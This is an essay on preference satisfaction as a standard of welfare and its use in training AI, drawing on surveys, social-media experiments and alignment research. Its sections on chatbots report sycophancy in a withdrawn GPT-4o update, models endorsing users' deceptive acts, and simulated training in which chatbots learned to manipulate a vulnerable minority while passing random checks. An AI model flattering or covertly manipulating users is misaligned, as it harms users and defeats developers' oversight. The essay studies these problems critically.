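In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 Cornell University students. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier.

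The two answers agreed 83% of the time across all the scenarios, and most disagreements went in the same direction. Of the Cornell students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the job that paid more, while only 1% gave the opposite answers. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

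Students' answers about what would make them happier and what they would choose conflicted more often for bigger decisions. Only 5% gave conflicting answers about whether to eat an apple or an orange, but 38% did about whether to follow their interests or pursue a more practical career. Nearly all of that 38% expected to be happier following their interests but would choose the practical career.

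Mistakes may explain some of these choices. The researcher Christopher Hsee has suggested that, when choosing, people give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. But only 7% of the students said that any mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. Concerns besides their own happiness also helped to predict their choices, especially a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Weakness of will doesn't explain the pattern. In 28% of cases, what people would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose, but these other concerns still mattered when the researchers analysed what people would want themselves to choose.

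A hedonist can conclude from this that people knowingly choose what is worse for them. A preference theorist can answer that the students wanted a purpose and a contented family as well as their own happiness. The survey therefore counts against using choices as evidence of happiness, but not against preference satisfaction. It also supports Hausman and McPherson's condition that preferences are evidence of welfare only when people choose with their own interests in mind, since some of these students plainly didn't.

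### A month without Facebook

Whereas the respondents in that survey only imagined their choices, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) studied a real one. In autumn 2018 the researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61% named a sum below $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people to a group paid $102 to deactivate or to a control group, and over 90% of the paid group complied.

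Leaving Facebook freed up an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being, measured by an index of happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by a small amount, 0.09 standard deviations, which is roughly 25–40% of what self-help, group training and individual therapy achieve. About 80% of the group agreed that the break had been good for them. Several weeks after it ended, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

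The sums people asked for to stay off Facebook suggest something very different. The average, adjusted to match American Facebook users as a whole, was $180 for four weeks. Across 172 million users, that values four weeks of Facebook at about $31 billion. After their month away, people wanted up to 14% less to stay off for another four weeks, but taking off the full 14% still leaves about $27 billion.

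The fall in price weakens people's original choices as evidence of their welfare. They may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, or a habit may have weakened, and someone who bases welfare on informed preferences can discount the first price for either reason. But people who had just tried living without Facebook, and mostly said it did them good, still asked for most of the original price to give it up. Allcott and colleagues don't claim to know whether the surveys or the prices are the better measure of welfare. They cite Benjamin's finding that people want things besides happiness, but also note that the sums people name are easy to manipulate.

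An objective list theorist who values knowledge would also see a loss in the break from Facebook. People who left knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, although their political views became less polarised.

The trial left out everyone who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook, who may get the most from it. It also measured only what happens when one person leaves and her friends stay.

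### Platforms that users wish did not exist

That limitation matters because people may use a platform mainly to avoid being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram in which college students' answers had real financial consequences. Both platforms made students better off by the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use of a product as given. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use a platform when others do, both made students worse off.

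An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Leila values a world without Instagram at £0 a month, using it along with all her friends at −£10, and being the only one without it at −£40. She would want to be paid £30 a month to quit alone, so an economist who looks only at that decision will conclude that Instagram benefits her by £30 a month. Yet she would pay £10 a month for it to disappear for everyone.

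Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a "product market trap". They say in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that their evidence for it covers only the students in the experiment. In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues surveyed people about 25 product markets and found that harm to non-users was common but arose in different ways for different products.

Leila's case counts against treating choices as evidence of welfare, but it supports preference satisfaction as a standard, because her problem is that she can't get the world she prefers. She is like the residents of the polluted lake, who would all rather everyone bought a filter but won't buy one alone. However much data a company collects on her behaviour, it will never see her choose a world without Instagram, because nobody can offer that choice to her alone.

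Within a single feed, a person's clicks can also conflict with what she says she wants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for people with the tweets they would have seen in a chronological feed. The algorithm favoured tweets likely to get clicks, likes and replies. It showed people more hostility towards their political opponents, which they said made them feel worse about those opponents. They didn't prefer the political tweets it selected to those in the chronological feed.

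Like the experiment with recommendations for ideal preferences, this is evidence against using clicks to measure preferences rather than against satisfying preferences. But when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feeds became less angry and possibly more one-sided. If people sincerely want to read only what they already agree with, measuring their preferences better won't make their feeds less one-sided. Anyone who thinks such feeds are bad for these users has to appeal to something other than the users' preferences, such as the value of understanding other people.

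### Chatbots that flatter

Training a chatbot on users' ratings of its answers can encourage flattery, even though ratings seem a better guide than clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

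A preference theorist can explain much of what went wrong. Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into a café, and gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls his plan brilliant. He probably likes the answer because he thinks it is true. He wanted an honest opinion and didn't get one. His thumbs-up is poor evidence of what he wants, just as Ron's request for the wrong medicine was.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile.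 Participants nevertheless rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made their quarrels harder to mend, and were more willing to use it again. Some of them would presumably have felt differently if they had known that it took nearly everyone's side. For them, the problem is again missing information. But someone might know this and still want to hear that she is right more than she wants her friend back. The preference-satisfaction theory implies that flattery is good for her, which many people will find hard to accept. The experiments don't show how many users are like this. They also measured what people intended to do about their quarrels, not how the quarrels turned out.

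Ratings can mislead developers even when most users reward good answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Extra safety training helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

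### Changing the judge

In all these cases, one could hope to find out what people really want and give them that, but this is harder if the system also changes what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that raters judge a chatbot's answers after reading them. Training can therefore reward anything that wins raters over, including flattering them, sounding authoritative and leaving out awkward facts.

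AI researchers usually model a decision problem with a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states", which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and moods, and give each cognitive state its own reward function. An action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. If no plan is best according to all the reward functions the person might come to have, they call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

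In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to being his ordinary self. His two selves score the system's actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

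Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the system acts twice. The total scores depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preferences count | Leave him alone twice | Show theories twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 − 100 = −200 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Bob's at each step | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |

The system should leave Bob alone according to his initial preferences, but turn him into a conspiracy theorist according to the preferences he ends up with, and he will agree afterwards that it was right to do so. A compromise is to score each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over two steps, the system should still leave him alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should show him the theories. Carroll and colleagues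 argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period come closest to this standard.

The last row also adds one Bob's −100 to another Bob's 100. This makes sense only if the two selves' numbers are on the same scale, which is no more obvious than it would be for two different people.

Sticking to a person's initial preferences has its own problems. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. The standard can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

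Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. The table below shows what seven of them recommend for Bob, Derek and Diana. Diana is on her sofa, scrolling through her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she will be glad of the nudge and want more.

| Standard | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each step | Convert him | Nudge her | Do nothing |
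| Preferences at the end | Convert him | Nudge her | Push him until the last step |
| Preferences at the start | Do nothing | Do nothing | Push him |
| Preferences they would have had without the AI | Do nothing | Do nothing | Push him |
| Preferences now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Do nothing | Push him |
| Preferences at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
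| No possible self may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

(The eighth lets the designer pick one set of preferences as the correct one, so its advice depends on the choice.)

Bob and Diana get the same advice in every row because Carroll and colleagues gave them the same numbers. Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers can't recommend both.

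The last standard in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone only if every self she might become would rate the plan at least as highly as inaction. A tutor could teach a child to read, for example, if the child would be glad of it both before and after. The standard's weakness is that inaction always passes, and is the only option that passes when a person's possible selves disagree sharply.

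Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to persuade users gradually, but it will serve clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but later loses users' trust. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it can also learn to persuade users gradually.

Someone who favours informed preferences could answer that the numbers don't reflect whether a person's new preferences rest on false beliefs, as Bob's do and Diana's need not. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers might want to score actions by what a person would think if his beliefs were correct, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate beliefs from preferences in practice. The answer also doesn't help with Derek's case, since he may know exactly how much he will hate being a poet.

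### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is hopeless to try to build systems that leave people's preferences alone, because people partly form their preferences by using things. They propose rules for how a system may change them. In their model, a person has several layers of preference: passing wants, practical goals, commitments that make up her identity, and general values. The system tries to improve her well-being, which for them includes both satisfied preferences and objective aspects of a good life, but only within five constraints:

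- Inner coherence: it may not create too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a craving at the expense of a commitment.
- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: it may not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it may not make her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where these affect her preferences.
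- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These rules can treat Bob and Diana differently. Reflective endorsement alone would let the system convert Bob to the theories, because he will be happy with the result. Epistemic integrity forbids converting him if the theories are false, but it allows the system to lead Diana to exercise.

Bounded influence is harder to get right. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap, at each step, between the preferences they expect with the system and those they expect under the baseline. They then cap the sum of these gaps:

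gap at step 1 + gap at step 2 + … + gap at the last step ≤ B

Suppose the trainer makes Diana slightly fonder of exercise, creating a gap of 0.1 that appears in the first week and lasts. If B is 2, the trainer breaks the limit in week 21, although her preferences haven't moved since week 1. The formula penalises lasting changes more than brief ones, which is reasonable for belief in a conspiracy theory but odd for a good habit. Designers could avoid this by choosing a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. Similarly, if a human trainer would have changed Diana just as much, the gap is zero. But designers would then be deciding which changes are acceptable when they choose the baseline.

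Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences already reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. A strict limit on influence would protect adaptive preferences like Vasanti's along with healthy ones. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure conflict between layers, how much of it to allow and how to estimate what people would otherwise have wanted. They would apply the strictest requirements only to systems that stay with people for a long time or influence them heavily. The proposal is a sketch that nobody has yet tested on a working system. It depends on judgements about which changes are improvements, but it does make designers write those judgements down.

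Users could set some of the limits themselves. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish imposing goals on people from letting them authorise a system to bring their everyday actions into line with their own higher-order goals. Such authorisation seems less paternalistic, but it doesn't avoid the problem of changing preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget what she said and order her fast food. If the assistant orders the food, her earlier instruction fails just when she needed it. If it refuses, it holds her to her earlier wishes, even though she may have had good reasons to change her mind.

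## Training AI on reasons, values and roles instead of preferences alone

Alice first asked her assistant to refuse her fast food and then asked it to order some, so it can't work out what to do from her preferences. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things that designers might make an AI system follow, and revealed and informed preferences are only two of them. A system may behave differently depending on which it follows. Suppose Owen smokes every evening and wishes he didn't want to. He tells a shopping assistant to repeat last week's order, which contained food, two packets of cigarettes and candles for his daughter's birthday.

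| What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what he says | Order everything again, including the candles |
| Intentions: what he means | Leave out the candles |
| Revealed preferences: what his behaviour shows he prefers | Leave out the candles and add the third packet he always ends up buying on Saturday |
| Informed preferences: what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well | Perhaps replace the cigarettes with nicotine patches |
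| Interests: what is objectively good for him | Leave out the cigarettes, whether he likes it or not |
| Values: what the assistant morally ought to do, by his standards or society's | Order the cigarettes, because smoking is his decision, but refuse to buy any for a child |

Gabriel favoured values, partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm someone else. This principle would let Owen direct his assistant within that limit. But people disagree about morality, and Gabriel thought developers who built their own moral theory into a powerful technology would be imposing it on everyone else. He wanted a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could accept.

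### The reasons behind a rating

A rater who prefers one answer to another usually has a reason, but a reward model learns only which answer she picked. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from a public collection of ratings. A user sends a chatbot the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it offers help, names the two words it can't understand and asks what they mean. The rater preferred the longer answer.

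The rater explained that the first answer seemed snarky and dismissive. A chatbot that learned from her explanation would become more polite, and its answers could stay short. Someone who saw only her choice might instead conclude that raters like detail, and train a chatbot to write more.

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, turns such explanations into a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a chatbot. It has four steps:

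1. A language model rewrites each rater's reason as one or more general principles, such as "avoid a dismissive tone".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. A language model uses each summary to predict which answers the raters chose, and the researchers keep the principles that predict best.

Raters mention only what comes up in the conversations they see. If a chatbot rarely insults anyone, few raters will write that it shouldn't. The researchers therefore also applied similar steps to statements from a survey that asked people how AI should behave in general. Their final list had ten principles, five from each source.

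They compared it with a list from an earlier method, in which a language model guesses the principles from raters' choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for their own use and 10 preferred the old one. When the researchers asked which list should govern AI for the whole United States, 40 chose the new one, 10 chose the old one and one was undecided. Another 50 people judged the principles one at a time and hardly distinguished between the two lists. Bell and colleagues conclude that the combination of principles matters. For example, the old list includes several versions of the principle that answers should be clear, detailed and well structured. Nobody would object to any of these, but the list never mentions truth or harm.

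This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collecting reasons, because the new list also drew on the survey. Participants explaining their choice most often mentioned factual accuracy, and many mentioned safety, ethics or fairness. All these themes were more common in the survey than in the raters' reasons. Fairness, for example, came up in 11.5% of survey statements but only 0.7% of the reasons. The result is therefore better evidence for asking people what they want from AI than for asking raters to explain their choices.

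Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model on each list. The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and social stereotyping. The model trained on the new list scored 62.4% and 42.3%, and the model trained on the old list scored 62.1% and 42.7%. One wouldn't expect better principles to teach a model more facts, but they might have reduced stereotyping. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new list and 37% of the other model's answers. They labelled the answers themselves, and the prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the difference might be smaller with other labellers or prompts.

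The method also depends on raters giving their real reasons. A rater whose employer asks her to justify her choices may give respectable reasons that didn't motivate her. Those reasons could be better training material than her real ones, but the fourth step keeps the principles that best predict what raters chose. If raters say they want accuracy but keep choosing flattery, "be accurate" will predict their choices badly and may drop off the list. The survey statements don't have this problem, because the researchers select them without looking at anyone's choices.

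Bell and colleagues accept that different lists can explain the same ratings equally well. They also regard their lists only as candidates that the people affected would still have to discuss and approve.

### Modelling the values behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from values such as kindness, health and beauty, so a machine should model those values to predict what someone would prefer in a new situation. They propose describing a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates the options by each value separately. Then she weighs the values against one another ("commensurates" them), though this may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides what to do, and her action may only roughly match her ranking.

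Nadia's Friday evening fits this model well. She ranked a different plan first for kindness, for fun and for health. When she weighed these values together, she judged that visiting her aunt was best, but she then decided badly and stayed on the sofa. A machine that had recorded only her choice would predict that she'd want the sofa next time. One that had learned all three stages could also predict that if a cousin had visited the aunt on Thursday, Nadia might well have thought the early night best.

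But the more detailed the model, the harder it is to learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many combinations of wants and biases fit anything a person does, and a model with several values and a procedure for weighing them allows even more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may not be enough, and suggest using language models, which have learned from human writing how people use words like "helpful" and "healthy". This could help a machine recognise that visiting a lonely aunt is kind. It wouldn't show how much kindness matters to Nadia compared with sleep, and the machine would probably have to ask her.

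Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems and institutions should use "thick" models of value. Philosophers call a concept like honesty thick because it both describes and praises an action, whereas "better" is thin because it only praises. A preference ranking is thin because it records that someone put one option above another, but not why. The ranking would be the same for a woman who works late because she loves her job and one who works late because her family expects it.

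Edelman and colleagues are almost as critical of written principles. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, and the chatbot is instructed to be helpful. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the questions. All three could count as helpful. If the company adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, the chatbot might start refusing medical questions too, which would be hard to predict from the wording of the instructions.

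Their solution is to restrict what counts as a value, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. One possible restriction is that a value must be part of what the person considers a good life, not just a means to it. Friendship would pass this test, but getting rich usually wouldn't. Another is that a change in someone's values counts as an improvement only if the new value corrects a mistake or omission in the old one.

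A project by Klingefjord and colleagues, which Edelman's group uses as a case study, shows how this might work. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. When people gave a slogan or a verdict, it asked what they would focus on when answering her. One person who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up caring about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience, and about how her choice related to her faith. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph" of which values people consider wisest in which situations. About 89% of participants agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

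That is a remarkable level of agreement on such a question, but part of it may come from the way the interview changes people's views. When someone who believes that Scripture forbids abortion agrees that the girl should talk to a mentor, she may have given up her view because the interview had no place for it, rather than expressed a deeper value. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that when people work out what they want in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell their own views from suggestions they accepted, and the same risk applies to these interviews. They also describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and say that few working examples exist.

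### Asking people about hard choices

Ruth Chang, who argued that careers in accounting and skydiving can be "on a par", wants machines to recognise such hard choices and ask people about them. *Human in the Loop!* argues that a machine could reasonably toss a coin if its options couldn't be compared at all, but that a choice being hard never makes a coin toss permissible, because the options are comparable and people have to decide what to stand for.

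Her example is recruitment. Suppose a school scores three applicants for a teaching post out of 10:

| Applicant | Exam results | Helping pupils who struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 9 | 5 |
| Marek | 5 | 9 |
| Lena | 10 | 1 |

If a computer gives both qualities equal weight, Priya and Marek tie on 7 and Lena gets 5.5. If Priya's exam score rose to 9.1, the computer would recommend her, but nobody on the committee would think such a small rise settled the choice. So Priya and Marek were never equal, by the small-improvement argument.

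In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang shows that another common method does no better. A computer can remove every option that another option beats on at least one score without losing on any. In the school's case this removes nobody, because Lena has the best exam results. The method can't distinguish the hard choice between Priya and Marek from the fairly easy choice between Marek and Lena.

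A range of weights would help here, though somebody would still have to choose the range. If exam results count for anything between 40% and 60%, Priya wins at one end of the range and Marek at the other, and both beat Lena throughout. The system could then drop Lena and ask the committee about the other two, and it would do the same if Priya had an extra tenth of a point.

Under Chang's proposal, as described in *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the committee should next discuss which values matter most for the post. Its answer affects both this decision and how the algorithm treats later applicants. If the committee decides to stand for helping pupils who struggle, the system gives that quality more weight from then on. Chang's team has also been working on an app that would guide people through the values at stake in their personal decisions. The project lasted one year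 and used simplified models, so it could show at most that the idea is workable.

Wang agrees with Chang that people can settle hard choices by deliberating, but argues that keeping a human involved won't be enough in many settings. A self-driving car chooses a path many times a minute, each time trading safety against comfort and progress. Its passengers don't have time to say which they value more before each choice.

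In cases like this, people could make the hard choice in advance. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transport. The researchers identified the rules that no other rule beat on every count and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once they have chosen, the computer can rank patients without consulting anyone. This is practical, but the computer will treat some cases as easy that a doctor would find hard.

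Wang also doubts that every hard choice needs so much care. A traveller who can't rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona can just pick one. Chang could reply that saving time is a good reason to toss a coin, even if the options themselves don't give one. For most everyday requests, the two views have the same practical result. Users would soon tire of an assistant that asked them to reflect on their values before every booking.

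The consultation also gives power to whoever takes part. Later applicants to the school will be judged by a standard that the committee set while comparing Priya with Marek. Those applicants had no say in the standard and may never hear of it.

### Written principles and their explanations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude mostly explains the company's reasoning and contains few strict rules. Claude should look beyond the literal request to the person's deeper goals and long-term well-being, and avoid flattery. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, a test based on higher-order preferences. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things. Under the February 2025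 version, the model should also briefly point out when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision.

Under both documents, the model should therefore consider more than people's immediate preferences, but it may not overrule them about their own lives. If a man asks for help putting his savings into a café, the model should point out the risks and then help him. Alice's assistant would probably remind her of her earlier request and then order the food.

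Telling people things they would want to know is only mildly paternalistic, if at all. But the model still has to decide which goals are worth mentioning. Reminding Owen about his lungs every time he orders cigarettes will annoy him, but never mentioning them will ignore a wish he has had for years. The companies also wrote these principles themselves. Publishing the principles lets outsiders criticise them, which is harder with a reward model, but the users whose long-term interests the principles describe never voted on them.

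Training on written principles can still involve comparing answers. Bell and colleagues trained their models with a version of constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model first answers a question, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the researchers train on the rewritten answers. Then another model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better, whether or not anyone likes either answer.

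Some evidence suggests that explanations are worth including. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not, apparently because it had learned only how to behave in cases of that kind.

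This fits the idea that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples do. But good behaviour in these tests doesn't show that a model has adopted the reasons, and the method may not work as well elsewhere. Later in 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in an update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

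### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They point out that developers already do something like this implicitly when they ask raters which of two answers is more helpful.

They suggest that a good assistant would:

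- remain uncertain about what the person wants, and not assume that a preference in one situation applies in another;
- admit that some choices are hard, and help the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best;
- respect the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and leave them free to change;
- respect other people too, for example by refusing to help with harming them.

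This gives Alice's assistant a better basis for its decision than her two conflicting requests do. A good human assistant might ask what had changed since her first instruction. She might say that her doctor had reassured her, or only that she was tired and hungry, and the assistant could respond differently in each case.

The proposal also changes what developers should do when people disagree. Suppose most of a company's users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted short stories. Maximising their preferences would mean providing the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may be better to give the copyright holders a veto, because they have a claim that the readers' enjoyment doesn't override. In their view, everyone the system affects should negotiate the standards for its role, and each should be able to accept the result as fair.

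Negotiating standards would be slow and might fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several answers. Developers could use standards that people would have agreed to in a negotiation. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could have its own standards. Where disagreement is dangerous, the parties would at least have a strong reason to agree on minimum safety rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people will find it easier to agree on some principles than on a single scale for measuring everybody's preferences, which seems right.

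Hypothetical agreements are less reassuring, however, because somebody has to work out what people would have agreed to. If OpenAI or Anthropic does this, the company is again setting the standards, now in the name of people it hasn't consulted. A real negotiation can also be unfair, since the copyright holders may have lawyers while the readers don't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair standards would require new political institutions as well as better technology.

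A role can also be a bad one. A casino might call its chatbot a good host for persuading a gambler to stay. Anyone who objects has to apply a standard from outside the role, such as the gambler's interests. Negotiation could supply such a standard if gamblers took part, but not if only the casinos and the software companies did.

### When people agree on something harmful

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, share this distrust of preferences but think negotiation could make matters worse. If the parties hold harmful values, they may endorse those values even under a fair procedure. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In some countries most adults think so. They also note that large majorities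 in many countries reject homosexuality.

They would instead give AI a fixed "floor". The AI would aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as over how much adult children owe their parents.

Kazeev and Phan want developers to judge advice by its results where possible, rather than by whether the user liked it. They note that patients who overestimate a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so a system rewarded only for patients' health could learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits. To prevent this, they treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do, so that no improvement in health could justify a lie. This deals well with paternalistic deception, but it still allows the system to use framing and emphasis,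 which can also steer people.

Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that the floor reflects Western values by saying that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. But this floor doesn't exclude their own clearest example, hitting a child at home, which by their count is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An honest assistant there would have to tell a parent about the harm hitting does, but if the parent still wanted advice on how to do it, the assistant could give it without violating accuracy, honesty or lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan say that developers should keep separate safety limits on requests that are lawful but harmful. To set those limits, developers would have to decide what counts as harm,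 because the floor doesn't define it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply to this criticism that, on the strictest version of their view, a standard must be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject, which is more than majority support. Children could reasonably reject a standard that lets their parents hit them, however many adults support it. But this reply depends on someone speaking for the children, and on the victims of a practice being able to see that they have a complaint. Vasanti, who thought being beaten by her husband was part of a woman's lot, might have accepted a standard that she had good reason to reject. A negotiator can say that she had such a reason only by relying on a view about how people ought to treat one another that doesn't come from the negotiation.

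### Improving preference training bit by bit

Despite these difficulties, Cameron Pattison defends preference-based training as piecemeal improvement, in which developers fix faults as they appear. Preference comparisons only have to make the next version of a chatbot somewhat better than the last, so this defence doesn't require the claim that a good life consists in getting what one prefers. Developers can also correct mistakes without first agreeing on what people's values are.

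There are good reasons to keep training AI on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning trips or solving maths problems, where people can usually say how much quality they would give up for a lower price. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI withdrew it within days and didn't need a theory of well-being to recognise the problem. Several of the alternatives can also be used to improve the existing method. Developers can collect raters' reasons along with their choices, give raters a clearer standard, or have the system ask for clarification when its estimates conflict.

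But developers can fix only the faults they notice, and preference data can hide some of them. Users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it, and average ratings would have revealed little about the few users whom chatbots manipulated in Williams and Carroll's simulations. If a product gradually changes what its users want, their ratings may rise even as it does them more harm. To catch these faults, developers need evidence besides ratings, such as how people fare after a month without the product, and some view of which results are bad.

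Pattison's approach can allow for this, since developers can revise their standards gradually too. They might start with a rule against flattery, find that it makes the chatbot cold towards people who are grieving, and add an explanation of when comfort is appropriate. Edelman and colleagues would expect each addition to have unforeseen side effects, which is a reason to test every change on cases it wasn't written for, as Kutasov's team did with its separate audits.
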